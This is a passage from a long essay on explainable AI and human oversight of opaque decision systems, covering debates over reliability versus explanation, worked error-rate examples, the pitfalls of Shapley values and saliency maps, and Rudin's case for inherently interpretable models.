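- Expert knowledge: specialists judge the system and its results.

According to Buijsman, Durán's later definition also covers how people specify, code, use and maintain a system. It would exclude a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces, however well it scored in tests, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

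This demanding notion of reliability requires some of the explanation it was supposed to replace. Experts can reject the face program just by knowing which inputs it bases its scores on. A list of inputs was not enough in the pneumonia case, because asthma is a sensible input and the experts needed to see that the model counted it in the patient's favour. Durán and Jongsma themselves add insight into a system's inner workings as a further indicator. At one point they call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require it.

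They have a better argument against relying on explanation methods alone. If a second algorithm explains the first, doctors need a reason to believe the second one, and it may be just as opaque. (An inherently interpretable model avoids this problem because it needs no second algorithm.)

They also write that reliability justifies doctors in believing a result but is not enough to justify acting on it. Buijsman's summary suggests a stronger claim, because he places them among those who think that a reliable system may be used in high-risk settings without an explanation. Suppose a reliable algorithm reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately. Another waits for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both believe the algorithm's result, and both are trying to put the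 baby's safety first. Under computational reliabilism, they can trust the risk estimate, but they still have to judge the tradeoff.

### When a doctor and a system disagree

Krishnan distinguishes several reasons for wanting interpretable systems and argues that none of them requires interpretability. The main reasons concern discrimination, justification and disagreement. She thinks auditors can detect discrimination from outcomes.

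People want a justification before they act on a system's output. Krishnan argues that an account of what happened inside a network would not provide one. Pedeferri relates her comparison to asking someone for the reasons behind an answer and hearing how their neurons fired. Krishnan thinks the system's reliability can justify relying on it instead. Her argument is persuasive against explanations that only trace a calculation. It is less persuasive against an explanation such as "three missed payments caused this refusal", which an overseer can compare with what they know about the borrower.

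Disagreement is harder to deal with. Suppose a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time about whether a growth is malignant, a system is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

probability that the system is right, given that they disagree = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

If the doctor knows only these rates, she should follow the system every time, whatever her own opinion. But she may know something about this patient that the system doesn't, in which case the average rates are no longer enough to decide whether to follow it. Krishnan suggests that it is enough to know which features the system considered. The doctor could then tell whether the system has already used her information.

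Buijsman doubts this, because in experiments people who saw how much each feature mattered rarely made better decisions. But those experiments tested a different kind of help from a plain list of inputs. Such a list can show the bank's overseer that the lending model receives data on missed payments but not on the government's payment holiday, though not whether the missed payments decided a particular refusal.

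### The double standard

John Zerilli and colleagues object that people demand more transparency from machines than from one another. Durán and Jongsma cite them to dispute the assumptions that AI must meet a higher standard than human decision-makers and that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. A doctor explains a diagnosis after making it, and her account may not match how she reached it. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, although few could fully explain how a scanner works.

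Buijsman replies that even imperfect human explanations are useful, because other people can judge the reasons and decide whether they agree. Giving and following explanations takes a lot of mental effort, and he thinks people would probably not bother in high-stakes decisions unless explanations improved those decisions. He offers no direct evidence for this guess about why people explain themselves. But someone who states a reason can be held to it. If a doctor says she refused to operate because of a patient's weak kidneys, a colleague can check the kidney tests and ask why she operated on someone with the same results last week.

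Machines held to the same standard as people would sometimes still have to explain their decisions. Judges usually have to give reasons for their rulings, so a system that took over a judge's work would have to do so as well. There is also a reason to examine a bank's lending model more closely than any one loan officer, because a single model can repeat the same mistake with every applicant. A bank's 200 loan officers make different mistakes, so an applicant refused by one might succeed with another.

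### Inscrutability as a choice

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, rejects the idea that some systems are impossible to understand. He borrows a distinction from logic between defining a collection by a rule, such as "even numbers from 1 to 9", and defining it by a list, such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Similarly, people can understand software through its design, meaning its purpose, requirements and the alternatives its makers rejected, or through its inputs, outputs and effects. If outsiders can do neither, he blames the power of the companies and agencies that control the system, since they must have had some reason to think it fit for use.

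He takes safety-critical engineering as his model. Aircraft designers start from invariants, which are properties that must always hold. For example, a pilot's control must move the right surface on the plane, so designers might install several motors in case one fails. They then present an assurance case, a set of documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended.

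An invariant can cover situations that nobody foresaw. If the bank had required that a payment count as missed only when it was due, its model would have treated borrowers correctly after the flood, even though no one had thought of floods. The bank would not have needed an explanation of the model, but somebody would have had to notice beforehand that a payment could be recorded as missed when it was not due.

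Other flaws are difficult to exclude by design. Kroll imagines a lending model that learns to use the quality of applicants' clothes. Good clothes may correlate with a good income, but they don't make anyone creditworthy, and he says developers should reject such a model during validation. To do so, they must find out that clothing affects the results, which may require a simple form of explanation.

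Kroll also argues that unforeseen behaviour doesn't excuse the people in charge. They can limit what a system does, monitor it and consult outsiders who might see problems that programmers miss. Failing to do so can amount to malpractice, as it can in medicine. This is a good answer to companies that treat harm from their software as beyond their control, but it doesn't help an overseer who must decide today whether to suspend the system.

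### Robbins's catch

In 2019 the philosopher Scott Robbins argued that the need for reasons depends on the decision, not on the kind of system that makes it. A refused loan calls for reasons whether a clerk, a scorecard or a neural network refused it. The catch, he argued, is that people can check a system's reasons only if they already know which reasons are acceptable. If a bank knows that debts and payment history should count and postcodes should not, it can write rules that use debts and payment history and no longer needs the opaque system. If it doesn't know, it can't tell whether the system's explanation is good.

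The catch works best for decisions governed by settled rules, such as whether a claimant's income is below a limit. In other decisions, people may know which considerations count but not how to combine them. The law school, for example, agreed to use grades and test scores but had no formula for doing so. People can also recognise a bad reason they would never have thought to forbid, as the pneumonia team did with the asthma rule.

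Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, argues that post-hoc explanations have no ethical value, whether or not people can verify the output being explained, although they can give scientists ideas to test. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy shows whether it is right, so an explanation adds nothing of ethical value. If a program picks the best candidate for a job, nothing can show that it was right, because the new employee may do well even though a better applicant was turned away. People can judge such a choice only by the considerations behind it, and Robbins thinks that post-hoc methods can't be relied on to show what those were. He compares them to an outside committee that guesses why a hiring committee chose someone without ever speaking to its members.

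People don't always verify a program's output in time, even when they could. In the mole example, doctors do a biopsy when the program classifies a mole as cancerous. If it wrongly classifies a melanoma as harmless, they may not do one, and the patient may learn of the mistake only when the cancer has spread.

Robbins's view of hiring also poses a problem for replacing explanation with reliability. If nobody can say which candidate was the correct choice, we can't measure how often the program is right. Robbins himself advises avoiding opaque models wherever people need to interpret the decision.

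### Ten thousand cases, two hundred of them unfamiliar

Even when people can measure reliability, an average error rate can hide the cases that matter most for oversight. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases, of which 200 are unlike anything in its training data. It errs in 5 per cent of the familiar cases and 50 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, while a person errs in 12 per cent of cases of either kind.

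| Who decides | Errors in 9,800 familiar cases | Errors in 200 unfamiliar cases | Total errors | Total harm if an unfamiliar error counts 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 490 | 100 | 590 | 2,490 |
| Person alone | 1,176 | 24 | 1,200 | 1,656 |
| System for familiar cases, person for unfamiliar ones | 490 | 24 | 514 | 970 |

The system makes fewer than half as many errors as the person. But if an error in an unfamiliar case does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the system does about 50 per cent more harm in total. The system becomes the more harmful of the two once an error in an unfamiliar case is about nine times as harmful as an ordinary one. Above that point, someone who knew only their accuracy, 94 per cent for the system and 88 per cent for the person, would choose the one that does more harm.

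Dividing the work between the system and the person is better than relying on either alone, and it doesn't require an explanation. The person only needs a warning that a case is unfamiliar, and can then decide it without looking at the system's answer. Sending an unfamiliar case to the person prevents 7.6 units of harm on average, so the combination does less harm than the person alone once the warning catches 110 of the 200 unfamiliar cases. False alarms do little harm by comparison, since handing over 100 familiar cases by mistake would cause about seven extra errors.

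A defender of reliability can therefore count such a warning as part of a system's reliability. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) accept the philosopher Thomas Grote's suggestion to use a measure of the system's uncertainty as a further indicator, but add that it can't establish trust by itself.

The example favours this solution by assuming that the warning can recognise unfamiliar cases and that the person's error rate stays at 12 per cent when she sees only 200 of the 10,000 cases. The warning might fail to recognise unfamiliar cases after the flood. If the person falls out of practice, as Bainbridge's operators did, and her error rate rises to 30 per cent, the total harm is 1,690, slightly more than if she had decided every case herself.

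Testers may also have no useful record of how the system handles unfamiliar cases. If the 200 unfamiliar cases divide evenly into 50 kinds, testers see four of each. A system that fails half the time on one kind still has a one in sixteen chance of getting all four right.

### How an accurate system can lead to worse decisions

Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, holds that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it may undermine either of two aims. The first is ensuring that a model works on data it wasn't trained on, and the second is getting the best decisions from doctors and models together. Buijsman's reply to the critics concerns the second aim.

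Buijsman reads the critics as relying on what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. A criminal trial, for example, is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. On this view, a decision procedure that uses AI is acceptable if it produces the right outcomes often enough. Buijsman accepts this standard for the sake of argument and tries to show that it favours explanation. He points out that accuracy is a property of the AI system, while the outcomes depend on both the system and the people who work with it.

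Suppose a reviewer checks all 10,000 of the system's answers in the example above. She wrongly overrides 10 per cent of the 9,410 correct answers and catches 40 per cent of the 590 wrong ones. The final decisions contain 941 + 354 = 1,295 errors, more than twice as many as the system makes alone and more than the 1,200 a person makes without it. Buijsman cites experiments in which people both ignored good advice and followed bad advice. He argues that explanations could help with both problems if they made it easier to see whether the system was using the right features in a sensible way.

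Removing the reviewer and letting the system decide alone would reduce the number of errors in this example to 590, but it would leave nobody to handle the unfamiliar cases, and the law requires human oversight for many high-risk uses. Buijsman's argument shows that outcomes depend on how people use a system, but not that explanations improve that use. He admits that common explanation methods have made little or no difference in most studies. He suggests that this is because they failed to make the systems understandable, which may be true but makes his claim hard to test until better methods exist.

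His other outcome-based argument is about correcting mistakes after a decision. Refused applicants need only a list of the data to object that the bank used wrong data or left something out. Some applicants, though, accept the facts and object to the reasoning. An applicant might argue that two missed payments during a hospital stay should not count as carelessness, but she can do so only if she knows that they led to the refusal.

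Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer have proposed a way around this. An applicant would suggest a different rule for drawing the line between approval and refusal, and testers would compare it with the system's own line. Buijsman thinks this could be valuable for challenging how a system works in general. But nobody knows exactly where an opaque system draws its line, so it is hard to say how the new rule differs or why it is better.

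The developers also need to prevent the mistake from happening again. Tesla's software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and people could guess why from the colour and shape. Subtler errors are harder to diagnose from outputs alone. Buijsman concedes that even with an explanation, a precise repair might not be possible, because developers can often do little except retrain the network on other data. He also concedes the critics' main point in principle. If an opaque system still gives better results than a less accurate but explainable process despite these difficulties, someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to reject it.

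### Reasons that people are owed

Other defenders of explanation think good outcomes are not enough. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know the rules that govern decisions about them so that they can plan, for instance by paying off a debt before applying for a loan. After a decision, they need to know enough to hold someone accountable for a mistake or unfair treatment. According to Buijsman, this view emphasizes people's ability to do these things themselves, which matters even if the outcomes would be the same without that ability.

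Seth Lazar, also a philosopher, argues that organisations gain power over people when they use AI to make decisions about them, and that in a democracy this power must meet standards of procedure and proper authority. He thinks explanations help people keep that power in check. A welfare office that secretly used a perfect algorithm would pay every claimant the right amount, but claimants could not check this or help control how the office treated them.

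These arguments would apply even to a system that made no mistakes, so improving accuracy doesn't refute them. They are most convincing where an institution exercises authority over someone, as a court or a welfare office does. They apply less strongly to a program that helps a doctor find a tumour, when the patient wants it found and is free to refuse treatment. They also don't establish how many mistakes people should accept in exchange for reasons. A claimant might well prefer a correct payment without an explanation to a wrong one with a clear explanation and a right of appeal.

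Openness about the system as a whole can meet some of these demands. Buijsman points to proposals that organisations publish a system's goals, the quantity it optimises, its performance and biases, and how well human oversight of it works. People could use this information to object to the use of the system. However, this information would not help someone who accepts the system but thinks it made a mistake in her case.

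### Moving the opaque system away from the final decision

Buijsman's solution is to ask for an explanation of the final decision, not of every system that contributed to it. Organisations could then still use an opaque system, as long as its output is not the decision itself or very close to it.

Zhang and colleagues developed a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would reduce the uncertainty most. It doesn't tell doctors whether a patient has sepsis. The doctor orders the tests, reads the results and makes the diagnosis. She can explain the diagnosis with the test results alone, without mentioning the system.

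Zerilli and colleagues describe a health insurer whose system scores each claim. The insurer automatically pays claims that score high enough and regularly checks these payments. An employee examines the rest without help from the system and approves many of them. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore get reasons from the person who rejected it.

In the third example, Dembrower and colleagues used an AI system in place of one of the two radiologists who usually examine every breast screening image. The radiologist and the AI examined the images independently, and if either found signs of cancer, the woman went for further tests. Those tests, rather than the AI, settled the diagnosis. This procedure saved a great deal of work and found more cancers.

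These designs avoid much of the trouble with oversight. The insurer's employee can't copy a wrong recommendation because she never receives one, and she keeps her skills because she decides whole cases herself. But the opaque system still has effects that an explanation of the final decision does not cover. If the insurer's system immediately approves 80 per cent of claims from cities but only 50 per cent of those from the countryside, rural customers wait longer even if every claim is eventually decided correctly. The employee's reasons for a decision would not explain the delay. A woman whom only the AI selected for further tests can't learn what in her image led to the selection. The sepsis system might fail to suggest the right test for a patient with a rare infection, and her doctor could then give a clear explanation of a wrong diagnosis. Buijsman notes that his solution assumes doctors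 remain able to judge which tests a patient needs.

These designs also work only if there is a final decision that a person has time to make. A driver can't wait for a second opinion about whether the car should brake, and the research leader's agent makes a final decision each time it answers a message.

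## Why explanations made after the fact can mislead

When an opaque system makes the final decision itself, as the bank's lending model does, people can only get its reasons from a post-hoc method. Robbins compares these methods to guesswork. Researchers have tested that suspicion mathematically and on models whose real reasons they knew. Their results matter for both claims, because a false explanation of a model can't help anyone judge a tradeoff or recognise a failure.

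### Four ways to explain a refusal

Suppose the bank's network estimates a 30 per cent chance that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses her. LIME, one of the best-known post-hoc methods, builds a simple model that only has to match the network for applicants like her. It makes, say, 500 copies of her application with small random changes and runs the network on each. It then finds the weighted sum that best reproduces the results, giving most importance to the copies closest to the original. If this sum adds two percentage points to the estimated risk for every extra €1,000 of debt, LIME reports debt as a reason for the refusal. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME in 2016 to show that the wolf classifier relied on snow. But *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) warns that the results can depend on how LIME alters the copies, and that a weighted sum may fit a complicated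 model badly.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. SHAP, a widely used software package, treats the applicant's data as the players and her score as the winnings. The method starts with the average score, which is the best estimate when nothing is known about her. It then reveals facts such as her income and debts one at a time, and credits each with the change it makes to the estimate. Since that change depends on which facts came earlier, the method averages over every possible order. The shares always add up to the difference between her score and the average. A model with 46 inputs has about 70 trillion combinations of known and unknown facts, so in practice the software has to approximate.

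For images, researchers often use saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to a model's output. The simplest kind colours each pixel according to its gradient, which is how much the score for a label would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A variant called integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

*When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes a counterfactual explanation as one that gives the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different outcome. For example, a program might find that the network would have approved the applicant with €3,000 less debt. Anyone with access to the network can check this by running it on the changed application, but the explanation may still be bad advice. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that such methods ignore that changing one input can change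 another. An applicant who switches jobs to earn more will also have spent less time with her current employer, which may count against her.

### Where a simpler account goes wrong

In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, making the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A user who can't tell which explanations are wrong has no reason to trust any of them.

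A second model built to explain the first can closely match its predictions and still give a false account of how it makes them. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal record but not race. In the data Rudin has studied, age and criminal record are both correlated with race, so an explanatory model could reproduce many of the predictions with the rule that Black people will be arrested. This would wrongly suggest that the original model uses race.

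Rudin's argument works against explanations meant to replace the whole model, but it doesn't rule out narrower statements. "The model would have approved you if your record had been clean" is far simpler than a network and leaves out most of what the network does, but it can still be exactly true of it.

The argument also doesn't show where the errors are, which matters a great deal for oversight. A stand-in for the whole model could easily be least accurate on unusual cases. Suppose a developer fits a short list of rules to the network's decisions on 10,000 applicants, 200 of them unusual. If the rules agree with the network on 98 per cent of the ordinary cases and only half of the unusual ones, overall agreement is still 97 per cent. Someone who sees only that figure wouldn't know that the rules disagree with the network on half of the unusual cases.

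LIME fits a new simple model to approximate the network for each applicant, so an unusual applicant gets as many altered copies as anyone else. Its explanation may accurately describe how the network reached its decision even if that decision makes no sense. After the flood, a faithful method would still report that three missed payments caused a refusal. Rudin's argument leaves open that a post-hoc explanation could help the overseer in that case, depending on how faithful the method is.

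### Does the model use the postcode?

Suppose a bank's credit score is the applicant's income, measured in points above or below the average, so the average score is 0. The bank also records a postcode index on the same scale, but the score ignores it. In this town, each applicant's income and postcode index are always equal. An applicant with a score of −2 asks how much income and postcode each contributed to it.

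With two facts there are only two orders in which to reveal them, so

postcode's share = ½ × (change if revealed first) + ½ × (change if revealed after income)

and the same formula gives income's share with the roles swapped. Three of the four estimates are easy. With nothing known the estimate is 0, with income known it is −2, and with both known it is −2. The difficulty is what to estimate when only the postcode is known.

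The interventional version of the method fills in the missing income with the incomes of all applicants, which average 0. The conditional version uses only applicants who share the postcode, all of whom score −2.

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| Only income known | −2 | −2 |
| Only postcode known | 0 | −2 |
| Both known | −2 | −2 |
| Income's share | ½(−2 − 0) + ½(−2 − 0) = −2 | ½(−2 − 0) + ½(−2 + 2) = −1 |
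| Postcode's share | ½(0 − 0) + ½(−2 + 2) = 0 | ½(−2 − 0) + ½(−2 + 2) = −1 |

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through a nearly identical example and concludes that the interventional version is right. An explanation of the model should describe what happens when its inputs change, and changing the postcode has no effect on the output. The paper also notes that SHAP's theory called for the conditional version, while the software used the interventional one as an approximation. Someone who had read only the theory would have expected −1 and −1 but might have received −2 and 0.

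Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from the website LendingClub, ranked the items in each applicant's data by each version, and reset up to ten items to the average in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much more with the interventional ranking, so that ranking would be more useful to a refused applicant. In another test, they simulated patients' response to a drug as the sum of the activity of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 because it shares credit among genes whose activity is correlated.

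So the question "does the model use the postcode?" has two defensible answers. One is no, because the bank could change the applicant's address to the richest street in town and her score would stay the same. The other is yes, because anyone who knows her postcode can work out her score, and people from poor districts are refused as surely as if the bank had scored districts. If a rule forbids lenders to take an address into account, the first answer shows that the bank complied. But if the worry is redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods, the first answer hides the problem and the second is the one needed. Which answer is right depends on what people think is wrong with discrimination, and an explanation method can't settle that. Chen and his colleagues suggest the conditional version as a way to detect reliance on a sensitive fact that developers have left out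 of a model, but they note that an ordinary check of correlations can do this too.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe further problems with both versions as a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The conditional shares depend on which facts the auditor includes. If the bank adds house values, and these also move exactly with income, each of the three facts gets −⅔, so income's share shrinks by a third although the score is the same. Two fairness audits of what is effectively one model can therefore produce different numbers.

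The interventional version has to combine facts that don't occur together. To estimate the applicant's score from her postcode alone, the software pairs her poor postcode with rich people's incomes, although nobody in town has both. This is harmless when the score is a known formula. But a trained network's training data included no such people, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary. Those outputs still enter the explanation, which can therefore be wrong even when the applicant herself is typical.

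*Causal Shapley Values* offers a way to separate an input's direct effect from its effect through other inputs, but the method requires knowing which inputs influence which. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) found researchers still divided between the two versions.

### Tests with a known answer

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its maps should look completely different. In the other test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised over 95 per cent of those labels but could only guess at new images, so its maps should also differ from those of a network trained on the correct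 labels.

When all the network's weights were random, the maps from plain gradients changed, as they should. So did those from GradCAM, which works on a late layer of the network instead of on single pixels. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, produced almost the same maps as before, both alone and combined with GradCAM. With integrated gradients, the signs of the numbers changed, but viewers could still make out the bird in the photograph. Adebayo and his colleagues compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. Its pictures look like plausible explanations because outlines often coincide with the parts of an image that people consider important.

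Researchers still use these checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the first one to a new image model, and the maps changed a great deal, as they should. Passing the check shows that a map depends on the network, but the map may still describe the network incorrectly.

In the study closest to the oversight claim, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations reveal a fault that the user doesn't already suspect. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for reading X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image. To create such networks, they trained networks to sort hand X-rays by the patient's stage of growth, with a tag pasted onto all the training images of children who had not reached puberty. They made other defective networks using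 a striped pattern or a blurred background, and repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as defective if adding the false signal to other images moved more than 85 per cent of them into the class it had learned to associate with that signal. They counted it as normal only if the figure was below 10 per cent.

An engineer who suspects that a network relies on the tag can check the saliency map of an X-ray that has one. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the correct explanation, four saliency methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the hand X-rays, so they highlighted the tag. But they also highlighted it for normal networks that didn't use it, with scores from 0.46 to 0.61. An engineer checking for this fault could therefore wrongly conclude that a normal network has it. None of the methods could reliably reveal the blurred background.

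An engineer with no suspicions might look only at X-rays without a tag, where the maps have no tag to highlight. The maps of defective and normal networks did differ on these images. For three of the four methods, their similarity on the hands was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. But she has no normal network to compare hers with, and an odd pattern of highlights on a hand would not lead her to think of a hospital tag. This is the hardest version of the task, since in practice she might come across a tagged X-ray by chance.

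The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without explanations, the median rating of a defective network was 4. Among people who had not been warned about false signals, explanations lowered the median to 3, which is still not a rejection. Among people who had been warned, only one method lowered it to 2. That method measures how much a network relies on a concept that the user names, so it requires the user to suspect the concept already.

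Rudin is more optimistic. She mentions a medical network that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, and says that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed it. The 2022 results from Adebayo and his colleagues suggest that this depends on someone looking at the right images. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc methods may detect unknown false correlations. Adebayo and his colleagues tested only images, and they say it is unclear whether their results apply to other data. For images, at least, the results are evidence that post-hoc methods are less useful for raising new suspicions, as the asthma rule did, than for confirming existing ones.

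### The same number for opposite behaviour

SHAP divides the difference between a loan applicant's score and the average score among the model's inputs, but these shares may not show how changing an input would change the score. Suppose a model uses only income, and an applicant scores 600 when the average is 650. SHAP must attribute the whole difference, −50, to her income. It would do so both for a model in which earning slightly more would raise her score and for one with the same average in which it would lower her score. She therefore can't learn from the attribution whether a higher income would help.

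Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem affects SHAP, integrated gradients and every other method with two properties. The shares must add up to the difference from the average. And if a model merely adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's share must depend only on its own function. Suppose a user tries to infer from the attribution alone how a model behaves near one applicant, for example whether it responds to a certain input. Let sensitivity be the probability of detecting the behaviour that the user can count on in every model that has it. Let specificity be the probability of ruling it out that she can count on in every model that lacks it. For any class of models about as flexible as neural networks,

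sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

This theorem describes the worst case, which real models might not reach. Bilodeau and his colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples per data set, they tested whether attributions showed if the output was sensitive to an input at all, and which direction of change in that input would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on tables, perhaps because the networks had learned simple patterns, but every method was about as good as guessing on images.

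They recommend testing the model directly, by changing an input many times and watching whether the output changes. Suppose a model's output never changes by more than its input does, and a tester wants to know whether a 5 per cent change in one input can move the output by more than 1 per cent. By their formula, n random trials detect such an effect with a probability of 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or 92 per cent after five trials. For ten inputs that may act together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a similar guarantee takes roughly 20,000 trials. An overseer can easily use this method to check whether the three missed payments matter. It is much less useful for finding a combination that nobody has thought of, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

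### When two explanations disagree

A bank that runs several explanation methods on the same refusal may get a different list of reasons from each. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that leading methods often disagree, and that the data scientists it studied had no principled way to decide which to believe. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) traces some of the disagreement to the baseline, the reference input that a method compares with the real one. The same feature can be important relative to one baseline and irrelevant relative to another.

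More recent work explains much of this disagreement but doesn't remove it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the two Shapley versions as answers to different questions, one about what would happen if someone changed an input and one about what an input reveals. On this view, −2 and 0 don't contradict −1 and −1, but it is a mistake to report either pair without the question it answers. This is a good reply to the complaint that methods disagree, but it doesn't help a user who sees only a bar chart labelled "importance".

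The choice of model can also make explanations disagree. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used one attribution method on pairs of models that made the same predictions on 20 data sets. In 76.8 per cent of pairs, at least one of the three most important inputs differed, and in 8 per cent all three did. In census data, sex could be among the top three for one model but not for another that made the same prediction, so an auditor looking for sex discrimination would flag only the first.

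*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs move together, no ranking that orders all of them can be both faithful to each model and the same across training runs. In a town where postcode follows income, one training run might produce a score based on income and the next a score based on postcode, with identical results for every resident. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one score and postcode first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same is false for one of them. The only way to avoid this is to leave the two inputs unranked.

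Some parts of an explanation are more stable than others. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept the prediction model fixed and compared explanations that used age as an exact number with explanations that used age bands. In up to 94 per cent of cases, the SHAP values changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same, yet the ranking of inputs hardly changed. If a bank were explaining a decision to an applicant, "mainly your age" would therefore be more reliable than "your age, by −0.31".

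Companies can also make a discriminatory model's explanations look innocent. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) concludes that a post-hoc audit can't certify that a model is fair.

### Models that are their own explanation

Rudin proposes building inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She calls it a myth that interpretable models are generally less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. She finds that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well when the data form a table of meaningful facts, such as age or number of late payments. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. Because the team could interpret the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how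 the data had been generated. Fixing these improved the predictions more than changing the method would have.

Her most striking example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. On data from Broward County in Florida, a program that searches for short lists of rules matched its accuracy with three:

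1. Predict an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20.
2. Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
3. Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person has more than three prior offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. A reader can see at once that it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no record, and can object to that. Readers can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know they are supposed to consider it themselves.

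However, the comparison between COMPAS and the three rules is weaker evidence about opaque machine learning than it seems. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it. Three rules can also match COMPAS and still do worse than the best possible network. Rudin writes that she has never come across a high-stakes use that needs an opaque model, but that is one researcher's experience up to 2018. The pneumonia model supports her view because it was as accurate as the opaque alternatives, and it too used a table of named facts.

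A short list of rules about pixels would be useless for explaining images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in accuracy there, but believes developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Researchers are now trying this with text as well. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that post-hoc methods come with no guarantee because ordinary training optimises only for prediction, and so never ties the output to anything a person could read as a reason. It proposes changing how models are trained.

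Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, agree with Rudin about post-hoc explanations but not about the drawbacks of the alternative. They object that such explanations are not unique, are not sincere and come after the fact. By "not sincere" they mean that the methods are designed to imitate a model's outputs, not to find the actual reasons for them. A Canadian bill introduced in 2022 called for "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction", which they think these methods often fail to supply. They also point out that blaming someone for a decision usually requires knowing why they made it, which a reconstruction can't provide.

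Unlike Rudin, they think the most accurate algorithms sometimes can't be made interpretable, in medicine and elsewhere. They would rather have lawmakers choose openly between accuracy and interpretability than accept the "fool's gold" of post-hoc explanation. They think society should use an interpretable model and accept some additional errors where reasons matter enough. In the screening programme described earlier, that would mean leaving 25 more people undiagnosed, and a patient might well prefer the opaque model. If the hospital uses the opaque model, on this view it should defend that choice with evidence of accuracy, and not add a saliency map to make the model seem understandable.

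"Fool's gold" is a fair description of an attribution presented as the reason for a decision. It is too harsh for a counterfactual that someone has checked by rerunning the model, because such a counterfactual is true of the model. For example, a bank could tell a refused applicant that it would have approved her with €3,000 less debt. She could rely on this as long as the bank kept the same model and her other data stayed the same, but she still wouldn't know whether the model treats her neighbours fairly.

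Making a model readable doesn't determine which factors it should use. In the town where income and postcode always match, the bank could print a readable scorecard based on either one, and every resident would get the same score. But the card would show which factor the bank had chosen, so residents could ask the bank to defend its choice and could see whether someone's score would change if her income rose before she moved house.

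## Whether language models can explain themselves

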